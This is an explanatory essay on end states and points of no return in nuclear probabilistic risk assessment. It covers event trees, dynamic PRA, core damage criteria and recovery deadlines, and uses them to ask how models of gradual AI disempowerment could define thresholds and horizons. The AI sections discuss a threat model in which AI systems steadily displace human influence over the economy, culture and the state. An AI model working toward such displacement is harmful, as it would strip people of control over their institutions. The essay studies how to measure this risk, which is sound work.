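# End states and points of no return for gradual AI disempowerment in dynamic risk models

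## What is an end state, and why does a dynamic risk model need one?

An end state is the category a risk model assigns to a possible sequence of events when the model stops tracking that sequence. In a model of a nuclear reactor, typical end states are "core damage" and "safe". The term comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that lists the accident sequences a system could follow and estimates the likelihood and consequences of each. According to *Dynamic PRA Prospects for the Nuclear Industry* (Wiltbank and Palmer, 2021), the method entered the nuclear industry with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted it as policy in 1995.

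Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have described a failure they call gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human participation, with no sudden takeover. Anyone who simulates that process and reports a risk will also need end states. Engineers can use a temperature limit for a reactor, but no agreed limit exists for a slow loss of influence.

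### Event trees

In a PRA, analysts work out what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They start from an initiating event, a disturbance that safety systems or people must deal with, and draw an event tree in which each fork shows whether the next line of defence worked. The NRC's 2013 glossary of risk terms illustrates this with a parachute jump, which is the initiating event. If the main chute opens, or if it fails and the reserve opens, the jumper floats to the ground. If both fail, the jumper dies. The tree has three paths, or sequences, and two end states, survival and death.

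Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose a club makes 10,000 jumps a year, the main chute fails once in 1,000 jumps, and the reserve fails once in every 100 jumps on which somebody needs it. The fatal sequence then has a frequency of 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one death in ten years. The two harmless sequences have frequencies of 9,990 and 9.9 a year, and because they share an end state the analyst adds them: 9,999.9 safe landings a year. In general,

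frequency of an end state = sum, over all sequences that finish there, of (frequency of the initiating event × probability of each branch taken, given the branches before it).

A reactor tree works in the same way with many more forks. Adding up every sequence that ends in core damage gives the core damage frequency, the main product of a Level 1 PRA. A Level 2 PRA follows those sequences to a release of radioactive material, and a Level 3 PRA continues to illness, death and economic loss outside the plant. A Level 1 analysis therefore stops well before anyone is hurt. Its end state is the point where one group of analysts stops and another may continue. The NRC defines an end state as the "selected" conditions that describe the plant once a sequence is over, and the analyst selects them.

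### What dynamic PRA changes

The parachute tree doesn't include time, but in a reactor timing often determines the outcome. A plant that regains power after two hours has had a different accident from one that regains it after ten. In conventional PRA, analysts account for timing by hand, building a limited number of sequences chosen to cover the worst of the cases that differ only in timing. In dynamic PRA, a simulation of the system generates the sequences, so timing and continuous quantities such as temperature enter the analysis directly.

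Conventional risk models also account for timing in many places, as Siu points out in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft opinion paper for NRC staff. Unlike dynamic models, however, they do not explicitly simulate the system's behaviour over time. Siu gives the example of a cooling pump that runs for only part of the period for which the plant needs it. A conventional analysis may simply count the pump as failed, although the heat it removed before it stopped gave the operators extra time. A simulation tracks the heat, so the analyst does not have to classify the pump as a success or a failure. If someone wants a discrete outcome such as core damage, Siu notes, the analyst can assign it at the end. Dynamic PRA thus removes many small judgements of success and failure along the way, and the result depends much more on the final judgement.

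Alfonsi, Rabiti and colleagues (2013), in *RAVEN*, describe how one such program works. RAVEN, which they developed at Idaho National Laboratory, represents the plant by a list of numbers θ(t), the state vector, which changes according to an equation of the form

dθ/dt = H(θ, t).

The current state and the time together determine how fast everything changes. Some entries in the list are physical quantities, which a separate reactor code calculates, and others are settings that the plant's control system adjusts. The simulation runs forward from the initiating event until it reaches an uncertain event. For example, a pipe may be more likely to break at higher pressure. The user marks levels on the curve that relates pressure to the probability of a break. When the simulated pressure reaches one of those levels, the program starts two new simulations from that moment, one with the pipe broken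 and one with it intact, and assigns a probability to each. The simulation also branches when a component has to act, because it may fail (a valve may stick, for instance), and at times the user sets in advance. Together, these branching simulations form a dynamic event tree.

Such a tree can grow very large, so every branch needs a stopping rule. *A Dynamic Assessment of an Interfacing System Loss of Coolant Accident* (Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir, 2017) lists three reasons a simulation halts in ADAPT, a similar program from Sandia National Laboratories and Ohio State University: it reaches a branching condition, it uses up the maximum simulation time, or the simulator crashes. A branching condition only produces further branches. A crash leaves the fate of the plant unknown, and the analyst has to decide what to do with that branch's share of the probability. RAVEN users can also set a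 physical limit, such as a maximum temperature for the cladding, the metal tube that encloses the fuel.

Some codes drop a branch once its probability becomes very small. Alfonsi and colleagues distrust this rule because a large tree may contain many improbable branches, and if the program discards them before they reach an outcome, the estimated outcome probabilities will be wrong. RAVEN does not let the user enter such a cut-off directly.

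*Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study*, presented by O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues in July 2026, proposes a common test problem for dynamic PRA methods. The initiating event is a station blackout, in which the plant loses power from the grid and its emergency generators also fail. Batteries keep the instruments and a few valves working for between two and eight hours, most probably about six. A steam-driven pump should start automatically after one minute and supply cooling water. With a probability of 0.00379 it does not, and the operators then have to work out what has happened, which takes a median of 365 seconds, and start the pump by hand. While the water is far above the fuel, the model doubles their chance of forgetting that step to account for stress, and it multiplies that chance by five when the water has dropped close to the top of the fuel. Physical conditions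 and human error thus affect each other, which is hard to represent in a tree drawn in advance.

O'Leary and colleagues stop a scenario once the cladding temperature passes a threshold and count it as a scenario with consequences. They call this "somewhat conservative" because the temperature might fall again fast enough to prevent significant melting. The threshold is a surrogate criterion, a measurable condition that stands in for the harm itself. It also settles by definition whether this particular core would have survived, which further simulation might have shown. The failure region becomes absorbing, meaning that a simulated history can enter it but never leave, because nobody calculates what comes next. In the reactor case, the resulting error is on the cautious side.

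An analyst needs end states to tell a regulator how often a plant will suffer a serious accident. A dynamic event tree yields the time of every branching and full curves for temperature, pressure and any other variable the user chooses to record. The analyst could publish these curves without defining end states, but calculating a frequency requires sorting them into those that count as serious accidents and those that do not.

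### The same thing in symbols

Write X(t) for the state of the system at time t, and A for the set of states that count as failure. In the blackout study, A contains every state in which the cladding is hotter than the threshold. The first-passage time τ is the first moment at which the system is in A:

τ = the smallest t for which X(t) is in A (and infinity if that never happens).

The model follows each simulated history, or trajectory, up to a horizon T, which engineers also call the mission time. It then reports the probability

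P(τ ≤ T).

Multiplying this by the frequency of the initiating event gives the frequency of the end state, the same quantity the parachute calculation produced by adding up branches.

The analyst chooses both A and T. Making A larger can only raise the probability or leave it where it was, and so can making T longer. An invented case gives an idea of how much can hang on the choice. Let some index start at 100, fall by one point a year on average, and wander at random around that trend with a standard deviation of five points over a year. (Mathematicians call this Brownian motion with drift, and a standard formula gives its first-passage probabilities.)

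| Failure set A | T = 20 years | T = 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Index at or below 70 | 47% | 84% |
| Index at or below 50 | 14% | 63% |

All four figures describe the same process, but someone who read only "the risk is 14%" or "the risk is 84%" could not know that.

Researchers have to make the same choices in real studies. Alfonsi and colleagues demonstrated RAVEN on a simplified blackout and followed it for 2,500 seconds. They sped the accident up so that a reasonable number of failures would occur within that time. The run produced 593 branches, which made up 290 complete histories. Temperatures rose until either the cladding failed or the auxiliary cooling came back. The edge of A was uncertain because the program drew the temperature at which the cladding fails from a range of about 1,255 to 1,700 kelvin. Two histories with the same peak temperature could therefore finish in different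 end states.

The horizon also makes it difficult to classify histories that reach T without having entered A. The simplest convention counts them as safe. That is reasonable when power has returned and the core is cooling. Wiltbank and Palmer describe a RAVEN analysis with a separate condition for success, in which a sequence was complete only when generator power had come back or the cladding had exceeded its limit. A slow decline may offer no event that marks success. In the table above, a history that stands at 71 in year 50 and is still falling counts as safe under the first rule only because the calculation has ended.

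### Gradual disempowerment as a trajectory

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI systems become cheaper or better substitutes for people, both kinds of influence weaken, even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none seeks power. Losses in one area spread to others, as when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape law and public opinion. The process ends with humans disempowered, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They believe the loss could become effectively irreversible.

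A dynamic model of this process would track quantities such as labour's share of national income (about 60% in the United States for more than a century), the share of widely consumed culture that people rather than machines create, and the degree to which governments depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. These quantities would form X(t). None of them is as well defined as a cladding temperature, but one can imagine a simulation that updates them each year.

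It is much less clear what to put in A. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question which thresholds or tipping points mark when human influence is critically compromised. Their terms suggest two very different candidates. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, or even grow richer, while their share of influence over the economy, culture and government shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. Including both conditions in A, rather than only the second, cannot lower the probability the model produces and may raise it a lot. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, summarizes the account as a systemic drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests, which gives a direction and a rough pace but no boundary.

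Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closer to the language of a risk model. They write effective human agency as a variable H(t) between 0 and 1, where 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong human influence, and they treat permanent disempowerment as an endpoint alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. They state that the interval is not a calibrated scale and does not provide a universal threshold. A threshold on H would also not be enough to define their endpoint, which requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that no realistic means of restoring it remains. Two societies with the same low value of H may differ on the second condition, so a set A defined by H alone cannot distinguish between them.

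Reactor modellers face a milder form of this problem. Whether a hot pipe ruptures depends on all the heat and pressure it has endured, which its present temperature does not reveal. O'Leary and colleagues therefore add a running total of damage to the model, calculated from the whole history of pressure and temperature, and use it to estimate the probability of rupture. A model of disempowerment could likewise include variables for whatever would allow people to take decisions back. However, engineers have an equation for the pipe, while neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Sienicki and Sienicki offer one for institutions.

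Choosing T is no easier. Unlike a blackout, gradual disempowerment need not begin with a particular event from which to measure time, so the modeller must pick a starting date as well as a horizon. The horizon would have to be years or decades instead of hours. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that a probability of reaching or avoiding such an endpoint is uninformative unless the period is stated.

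PRA already uses an end state that has no settled definition. Many reactor studies report the frequency of a "large release" of radioactive material, but according to the NRC glossary, the term has no universally accepted definition and the Commission has not approved one. The glossary refers to an "inherent arbitrariness", since the harm from a release depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. Analysts adopt their own definitions, so results from different studies may not be comparable. NRC staff have considered definitions that measure different things. One is based on early deaths, another on what fraction of the core's radioactive material escapes and when, and another includes any release from an accident that has severely damaged the core, broken the primary cooling system and breached the containment early. Each of these definitions names something that an analyst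 can look for in a simulated accident. The variable H(t), by contrast, has no calibrated scale, so a modeller could not yet check a simulated history against it.

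## How do nuclear engineers decide that a reactor core counts as damaged?

The core of a water-cooled reactor is a set of fuel-filled cladding tubes standing in water. If the water boils away, the tubes heat up, react with steam, burst and eventually melt. This takes minutes in some accidents and hours in others, and no single event marks when the core becomes damaged, so engineers have to choose a point. Their choice determines which accident sequences count toward the core damage frequency.

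### From a verbal definition to a number

The NRC's glossary defines core damage as "sufficient damage" that could lead to a release of radioactive material from the core, where the release could affect public health. The definition gives no threshold for the amount of damage, the probability of a release or of health effects, or the severity of those effects, which could range from a few extra cancers to many early deaths. The glossary's discussion narrows this somewhat. A Level 1 PRA counts the onset of core damage, the point at which a release becomes possible unless someone stops the process immediately. The damage must also be bad enough to harm people outside the plant if the material escaped from both the reactor vessel and the containment, the strong building around the reactor. An analyst applying this literally would have to work out what would happen if every later barrier failed.

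A core can be damaged without any of its fuel melting, because damage begins before melting does. People sometimes use "core damage" and "core melt" as synonyms, which is a mistake according to the glossary.

The industry standard for PRA, issued by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, defines core damage in more physical terms. A core counts as damaged when it is no longer covered by water and has heated up "to the point at which prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage are anticipated". Enough of the core must be involved that its release would affect the health of people off the site. A simulation can calculate water levels and oxidation, but the definition doesn't specify how long "prolonged" is, what counts as "severe" or how much of the core must be involved.

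Esmaili, Helton and colleagues (2011) needed a criterion for core damage before they could check the NRC's own plant risk models in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria*. They counted the core as damaged once the hottest piece of cladding passed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C, or 1,478 kelvin). They note that core damage has no universal quantitative definition, and that they used this temperature as a surrogate because they were not carrying out a full Level 3 analysis. If they had calculated health effects for every sequence, they could in principle have applied the verbal definition directly.

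The surrogate also shapes the event tree. A conventional PRA covers tens of thousands of combinations of failures, too many to simulate individually. Analysts simulate a few cases, see which ones stay below the limit, and write the results into the model as success criteria, the minimum equipment needed to stay below it. For example, operators can cool some reactors in an emergency by pumping cold water in and venting steam through relief valves. Six of the NRC's plant models required two open valves for this. After the simulations, the staff reduced the number to one. A sequence in which one of two valves sticks shut, which the older models would have counted as core damage, can now end as "safe".

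### Why 2,200 °F?

The cladding is an alloy of zirconium, and hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam:

Zr + 2 H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2 H₂ + heat.

The reaction gives off heat, which makes the metal hotter and speeds up the reaction. At moderate temperatures the steam carries this heat away and the oxide layer grows slowly, but at high temperatures the reaction can heat the core faster than the radioactive decay of the fuel does.

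Oxidation also makes the cladding brittle, because some of the oxygen dissolves in the metal under the oxide layer. The tube may hold together while it is hot and then shatter when cold water floods back in, so water that returns too late may break up the core. Fragments of cladding and fuel can then block the channels through which the water has to flow.

The NRC's rule on emergency cooling systems, section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits these effects. The NRC's *Compendium of Analyses to Investigate Select Level 1 Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) lists three of the rule's limits as they stood in 2012. The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200 °F, the oxide layer may not exceed 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what the core would give off if all its zirconium reacted. The rule is meant to keep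 the core in a condition that water can still cool, and other regulations deal with radiation doses.

Designers have to show that a plant's emergency cooling would keep the core within these limits. A core does not suddenly break at 2,201 °F. PRA analysts defined failure as crossing a design limit, so the surrogate includes a safety margin. In the regulation, the margin covers uncertainty in calculating what happens when a large pipe breaks. Esmaili and colleagues kept it partly because they wanted one number that would work for every kind of accident and their own calculations had uncertainties.

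Esmaili and colleagues tested candidate criteria for core damage against the temperature at which zirconium oxidation becomes faster and more energetic, about 1,580 to 1,600 °C according to a standard formula. They simulated nine accidents, five at the Surry plant in Virginia and four at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, using MELCOR, a program that calculates how severe accidents develop. For each criterion, they measured how long before this shift the core met it. One criterion was met 30 minutes after the coolant leaving the core reached 1,200 °F, which was too late because rapid oxidation could already have begun.

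Esmaili and colleagues acknowledge that the shift to rapid oxidation is itself a surrogate, so their test compares one temperature with another and does not measure harm to anyone. The test is still informative because the chemistry gives reason to expect severe damage soon after the shift.

### Thirteen criteria compared

For the *Compendium*, NRC staff and a contractor, Energy Research, examined how much the choice of criterion matters. They defined thirteen criteria and recorded when simulated accidents at three plants met each one. They started with four basic accidents and then varied the assumptions.

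Two of the accidents occur at Byron, a pressurized-water reactor. In one, the plant loses a direct-current (DC) bus, which supplies electricity. The steam generators dry out, and the pressure rises too high for the available safety pump to force water into the reactor. The other begins a day after the reactor has shut down, when a pipe outside the containment starts to leak about 1,000 gallons a minute and nobody responds. At Surry, also a pressurized-water reactor, a steam generator tube breaks and the plant uses up its tank of emergency water, which nobody refills. At Peach Bottom, a boiling-water reactor, a steam-driven pump works during a blackout until the batteries run out after eight hours.

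The table gives the hours from the start of each accident until the core met each criterion.

| Criterion | Byron, loss of DC bus | Byron, shutdown | Surry, tube rupture | Peach Bottom, blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water below top of fuel | 1.35 | 0.75 | 34.67 | 9.60 |
| Water below two-thirds of fuel height | 1.47 | 0.79 | 36.47 | 9.97 |
| Water below one-third of fuel height | 1.58 | 3.12 | 37.00 | 10.38 |
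| Cladding above 1,200 °F | 1.66 | 2.87 | 37.17 | 10.36 |
| Coolant leaving core above 1,200 °F | 1.68 | 2.93 | 37.40 | 10.44 |
| First noble gases escape from fuel | 1.81 | 3.16 | 37.57 | 10.69 |
| Hydrogen above 1% of potential | 1.88 | 3.32 | 37.63 | 10.83 |
| More than 3% of caesium escapes from fuel | 1.81 | 3.16 | 37.63 | 11.14 |
| Cladding above 2,200 °F | 1.91 | 3.34 | 37.90 | 10.99 |
| Oxide above 17% of cladding thickness | 1.94 | 3.55 | 37.90 | 11.07 |
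| Cladding above 2,500 °F | 1.92 | 3.37 | 38.07 | 11.05 |
| Cladding above 2,876 °F | 1.93 | 3.39 | 38.13 | 11.09 |
| Cladding above 3,000 °F | 1.94 | 3.40 | 38.15 | 11.10 |
| Gap between first and last | 0.59 | 2.80 | 3.48 | 1.54 |

Most of each gap came before the cladding reached 2,200 °F. After that, the core met every remaining criterion within about 15 minutes in all four accidents, and within two minutes in the Byron bus accident, so the 2,200 °F and 3,000 °F criteria give nearly the same time. Choosing between a water level and a high temperature matters much more. By the time the cladding reached 2,200 °F, an average of 86% of the core was uncovered, and at Surry the water had fallen below the bottom of the fuel.

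The slower the accident, the more time passes between the first criterion and the last. In the Byron shutdown accident, the analysts varied only the size of the leak. The gap was 34 minutes with five times the original opening and 7.2 hours with a twentieth of it. Timing also varied between two limits from the same regulation. The core crossed the hydrogen limit about a minute before the 2,200 °F limit in the original accident, but three hours before it with the smallest leak, presumably because the cladding spent longer at temperatures where it oxidizes steadily without running away. If the method is used on a process that lasts decades, criteria that almost coincide in a fast collapse may therefore give very different dates.

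In some simulations, the criterion also determined whether the core counted as damaged. In one variant of the Byron bus accident, the reactor shut down earlier, 11 seconds after the start. The water still fell below a third of the fuel's height, but the cladding peaked at 850 °C and the fuel released no gas. In another variant, the fuel produced 20% less heat and the cladding stayed below about 690 °C. Both cores count as damaged under the traditional criterion for pressurized-water reactors, water below the top of the fuel, but not under the 2,200 °F criterion. Four shutdown cases in which emergency pumps restored the water also change category, so the classification depends on the criterion in 6 of the 23 Byron simulations.

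The time horizon can have the same effect. NRC staff explain in the glossary that, by convention, a Level 1 analysis of equipment failures and human errors usually follows an accident for 24 hours, because operators would by then have several other ways to deal with it. At hour 24 of the basic Surry accident, the fuel was still fully under water, and a simulation that stopped there would have found no damage by any of the thirteen criteria. But the emergency water tank had already run dry, and the core began to uncover about ten hours later.

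Some of these thirteen criteria overlap, and some depend partly on how the model was built. MELCOR releases noble gases when the cladding reaches 1,173 kelvin, so "first noble gases escape" is in effect a temperature limit. The Byron model places more than 3% of the caesium in the gap between fuel and cladding, so the core always meets the caesium and noble gas criteria at the same moment. The definition of "water level" also varies between models. The Byron calculation uses the level the water would have without steam bubbles, while the other two include the bubbles. Of those two, Surry's takes the lowest level in any of the model's five core rings, and Peach Bottom's uses the level in the middle ring.

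Peak cladding temperature also omits part of the standard's verbal definition, which requires damage to enough of the core. It measures only the hottest spot. This hardly matters in these simulations, because most of the core has lost its water by the time one spot reaches 2,200 °F. It could matter in an accident that overheated a small part of the core and left the rest under water.

### One number at power, several at shutdown

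For accidents that start at power, NRC staff and their contractor endorsed 2,200 °F as the threshold for core damage when using MELCOR, because it was neither overly conservative nor overly optimistic. If they had used the water level reaching the top of the fuel, they would have counted cores as damaged that never released any gas. A much higher temperature would have added a few minutes before a core counted as damaged and left less margin for error.

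They were less sure about shutdown, where a single criterion "may not be sufficient". They suggested combining three: water below one-third of the fuel's height, cladding above 2,200 °F, and more than 3% of the caesium released. For an analyst who can use only one criterion, they described the one-third water level as a precursor of fuel damage and the 2,200 °F cladding temperature as a precursor of significant fuel damage.

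The simulations suggest why water level deserves more weight at shutdown. A day after shutdown, the fuel at Byron gives off about 21 megawatts of heat, compared with nearly 3,600 at full power, so water can remain partway down the fuel for a long time without serious overheating. In the basic shutdown accident, the level fell below two-thirds after 47 minutes and took over two more hours to reach one-third. The fuel later released gas in all ten shutdown simulations where the level fell below one-third, and in none of the four where it stayed above. The one-third level did not separate the Byron bus cases this way, because the two cores that avoided gas release had also dropped below it. The shutdown result comes from one plant and a study that its analysts called a first foray into the subject, so it only weakly supports a general rule.

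The right criterion also depends on the analysis tool. A spreadsheet that estimates operators' available time from water level alone gives no cladding temperature to check. With programs known to underestimate how fast an uncovered core heats up, analysts commonly use a lower temperature threshold, 1,200 °F. The lower threshold compensates for the program's error, so analysts need to reconsider it before using it with a more accurate program.

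The choice of criterion also depends on the purpose of the analysis. An analysis of when a plant should activate its accident management organization might need a different criterion from a Level 1 PRA, and some severe accident guidelines already use a core-exit coolant temperature of 1,200 °F as their transition point. The *Compendium* also warns that some local fuel damage may occur before the core reaches any of the recommended limits.

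### What happens after "core damage"

Two accidents with the same Level 1 end state can pose very different dangers to the public. In one, the containment may be sealed and its cooling sprays working, while in the other, a broken steam generator tube may let radioactive material bypass the containment. The label "core damage" doesn't distinguish between them, so analysts have to recover the missing information for a Level 2 analysis.

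They do this by grouping the sequences again. In the glossary, NRC staff define a plant damage state as a group of sequences that share the features relevant to what happens next, such as how the accident is progressing and which containment and safety systems still work. Often a further event tree, called a bridge tree, records the condition of systems that did not affect whether the core was damaged but will affect how far the accident spreads. Grouping keeps the number of detailed calculations manageable, but it means treating every sequence in a group alike.

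Each plant damage state becomes the starting point for another event tree. An example in the glossary branches on whether the containment is isolated, whether operators have lowered the pressure in the reactor, and whether they stop the damage before the molten core breaks through the vessel. It also covers a later break in a steam generator tube, failure of the containment when the vessel breaks, and the potential for early deaths. An accident recorded as a failure in Level 1 can therefore still end without a large release.

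Analysts sort the outcomes into release categories by features such as the amount, timing and location of the release and the materials involved. One major NRC study simplified further by placing 60 radioactive isotopes in nine groups with similar chemical and physical behaviour. Only the Level 3 analysis that follows estimates the harm that the NRC ultimately wants to limit. Under the NRC's safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the average risk of prompt death that people living within a mile face from all other causes. A similar goal covers fatal cancers within ten miles.

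Many decisions about operating reactors rely on an intermediate end state called a large early release. The PRA standard counts a release as early if it happens before emergency measures outside the plant, such as evacuation, have taken effect. A release after six hours could therefore be early at one site and late at another, depending on how quickly people can leave. An early release is large if it has the potential to cause early health effects, and small if it has very little potential to do so. Analysts set the number of hours and the quantity of radioactive material for the plant they are studying, since the definition specifies neither.

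For new reactors, the NRC uses the frequency of large releases rather than large early releases, although "large release" still has no approved definition.

### What makes a surrogate acceptable

The PRA standard lets analysts choose their own number but requires them to defend it. They must either adopt the standard's verbal definition of core damage or justify another, and then specify the measurable surrogate and give the basis for it. Esmaili and colleagues based their case for 2,200 °F on five properties:

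- In every accident they simulated, the core reached it before rapid oxidation began.
- It was not overly conservative.
- It worked equally well for pressurized-water and boiling-water reactors.
- The time between reaching it and the start of rapid oxidation was fairly similar from one accident to another.
- It agreed with the existing regulation.

Agreement with the regulation makes the number easier for others to accept, but the evidence that it predicts damage comes from the simulations. A regular interval between crossing the threshold and rapid oxidation is especially useful, because it means that operators have roughly the same amount of warning in different accidents. If one core had minutes left at 2,200 °F and another had days, the same label would cover two very different situations.

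Analysts also look at how close the results come to the damage limit. In 15 simulations of pipe breaks at least six inches wide at Surry, the hottest cladding in any successful case reached 812 °C, almost 400 °C below the limit. MELCOR may be less accurate for large breaks, but an error of 100 °C would not have turned those successes into failures. Esmaili and colleagues also checked whether the limit was so cautious that analysts would count cores as damaged when operators could easily save them. They simulated blackouts in which DC power returned and found that the margin was not excessive. When results do fall close to the limit, analysts can treat the damage temperature as a probability distribution, as the *Compendium* does in one analysis, or calculate the latest time at which restarting the pumps would still prevent damage.

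A surrogate for gradual disempowerment could easily meet the formal part of this standard. For instance, a modeller could choose a value of labour's share of national income, which is measurable, as the threshold. To justify that value, the modeller would need to show that societies that fall below it usually go on to lose the ability to influence their institutions, that societies above it usually do not, and that the delay is reasonably consistent. Nuclear engineers can justify their thresholds because they have models of what happens afterwards to the core, the containment and the public, and have compared parts of those models with experiments. A modeller of disempowerment would have to build similar models of what follows the threshold before anyone could judge whether it was in the right place.

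## In a reactor accident, when is it too late to recover?

Analysts use a core damage threshold to classify accident sequences, but operators need to know how late they can restore cooling and still prevent core damage. That deadline may fall minutes or hours before the core reaches the threshold, and some actions still help after the deadline.

### The latest successful restart

For the *Compendium*, NRC staff and their contractor also simulated six station blackouts in which operators restart some cooling equipment. They noted when the hottest cladding would pass 2,200 °F if nobody intervened. They then found the latest restart time that would keep the core below that temperature, to within about five minutes.

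| Accident | Equipment restored | Core damage without it (hours) | Latest successful restart (minutes before damage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, steam-driven pump runs until the batteries fail | Emergency injection pumps | 10.99 | 5 |
| Peach Bottom, steam-driven pump never runs | Emergency injection pumps | 1.17 | 5 |
| Byron at full power, no backup water for the steam generators | One of two sets of injection pumps | 2.58 | 7 |
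| Byron at full power, backup water for five hours | Both sets of injection pumps | 10.43 | 5 |
| Byron shut down | One set of injection pumps | 15.87 | 7 |
| Byron shut down | Closed-loop cooling pump | 15.87 | 119 |

In the five cases where the restored pumps could inject fresh water, they took five to seven minutes to stop the fuel from overheating, whether core damage was due after 70 minutes or after nearly 16 hours. An analyst who treated the time of core damage as the deadline for restarting the pumps would therefore be wrong by only a few minutes in these cases.

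### Why one pump had to start two hours early

Both Byron shutdown cases involve the same accident. The reactor is already shut down when the plant loses power and the pump that removes the remaining heat stops. The water heats up and the pressure rises until a relief valve opens, lets out some steam and closes. In the simulation, the valve repeats this cycle until it sticks open on the 513th, 14.0 hours after the start, and the reactor rapidly loses water.

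The closed-loop pump draws hot water from a pipe connected to the reactor, sends it through a cooler and returns it. This removes heat but adds no water. If operators restart the pump seven minutes before the valve would stick, the pressure falls, the valve stops cycling and the core survives. If they restart it five minutes after the valve has stuck, the pump runs for about an hour and then fails again, because the reactor keeps losing the water the pump needs. The late restart delays core damage by about 1.3 hours, to roughly hour 17. In a model that covers only 17 hours, this failed rescue could therefore be recorded as a success.

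The emergency injection pumps draw from a large tank outside the reactor, so they can replace the water that escapes through the valve. Operators can therefore start them almost two hours later and still save the core.

Let τ be the time of core damage if nobody acts, and r(a) the latest time at which action a still prevents it. In the Byron shutdown accident,

τ = 15.87 hours, r(closed-loop pump) = 13.89 hours, r(injection from the tank) = 15.75 hours.

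If operators can take either action, their deadline is the later of the two actions' deadlines, 15.75 hours. If the tank is unavailable, the deadline falls to 13.89 hours, even though the core is in the same state. After the valve sticks, a plant with only the closed-loop pump spends almost two hours on course for core damage while its cladding is still below the limit.

The 119 minutes also depend heavily on the assumption about the valve, as the NRC staff point out. They took the probability of sticking as 0.00135 per cycle, which makes the probability that the valve has stuck by cycle n

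1 − (1 − 0.00135)ⁿ.

This probability reaches 50% at n = 513, which means the analysts chose the median. The same formula gives a 10% chance that the valve sticks within the first 78 cycles and a 10% chance that it lasts beyond about 1,700. A dynamic PRA could draw the failing cycle at random in each simulated history, and the deadline for restarting the pump would then vary between histories.

A model of gradual disempowerment would omit this kind of deadline if it reported only the year in which some index crossed a threshold. For example, if legislation were the only remedy, it might stop working once governments no longer depended on their citizens, which could happen well before the index crossed the threshold.

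### People need time too

The restart times in the table are measured from when the pumps start running. They exclude the time needed to realign valves and reset safety interlocks, and they assume that operators are doing nothing else that affects the water supply, such as lowering the pressure.

Specialists in human reliability, who estimate how often operators fail at a task, add the missing time. Tyrväinen, Karanta and colleagues (2019), in *Prolonged available time and safe states*, a review for the Nordic nuclear industry, reproduce the timeline that NRC guidance uses. It starts with the system time window, which runs from the start of the event until the action no longer helps. Subtracting the delay before operators notice a cue gives the time available. The time required is the time to understand the problem and decide what to do, plus the time to do it. The margin is then

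(time available − time required) / time required.

In the Peach Bottom blackout where the steam-driven pump never runs, core damage comes at minute 70, so the injection pumps must start by minute 65. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators notice the problem after 10 minutes, need 15 minutes to diagnose it and 20 more to get the pumps running. They then have 55 minutes available and need 35, a margin of 57% over the time required. They must begin the diagnosis by minute 30, which is 40 minutes before core damage.

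Under the NRC guidance, the system time window typically closes when the core or a component suffers irreversible damage. For the Byron closed-loop pump, it closes when the relief valve sticks.

The NRC's 2020 report *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* gives another example of how narrow the window can be. It includes simulations of the Duane Arnold plant, a boiling-water reactor in Iowa. In two of the runs, a steam-driven pump failed at hour 4, when the water level was already low, and operators had to lower the reactor's pressure so that a portable pump could inject water. When the portable pump started at hour 5, the cladding peaked at 543 °C and the core survived. In the other run, operators lowered the pressure half an hour later and started the pump at hour 6, which was too late to save the core.

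Real recoveries can take much longer. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors suffered core damage. Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016) recount in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* that vehicles carrying mobile power supplies began to arrive about six hours after the blackout. Workers did not finish the first connection, to a system in Unit 2, until the following afternoon. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the equipment and cables. An analyst who counted the power as available when the first vehicle arrived would have been wrong by most of a day, and a model of Unit 2 alone would have left out the explosion.

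### Recovery after core damage: Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 also involved a relief valve that stuck open. *Revisiting Insights from Three Mile Island Unit 2 Postaccident Examinations and Evaluations* (Rempe, Farmer and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the accident from instrument records and later examination of the debris. The plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, the pressure rose, and the valve opened and failed to close. The reactor was losing water, but a high water level in one tank led operators to believe that the whole cooling system was nearly full, so they reduced the emergency cooling. The top of the fuel was uncovered about two hours into the accident.

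Core temperatures probably reached 1,077 °C between minutes 150 and 165. The reaction between steam and zirconium then sped up, and the cladding began to melt. Part of the core must therefore have passed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) before minute 174, when operators restarted a coolant pump for about 19 minutes. By then, analysts doing a Level 1 PRA would have classed the accident as core damage and ended their analysis of it.

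Water from the pump cooled the outer part of the core, although the sudden cooling and steam may have shattered the brittle fuel rods into rubble. At minute 200 operators turned on the high-pressure injection system, and by about minute 207 the reactor vessel was full again. But little water could get into the solid mass that had formed in the middle of the core, and the mass kept heating up. Its crust broke between minutes 224 and 226, and molten material poured into the bottom of the vessel. The pressure record indicates that this material boiled water there for at least 15 minutes. Operators restored steady heat removal 15.5 hours into the accident, when they restarted one of the main coolant pumps.

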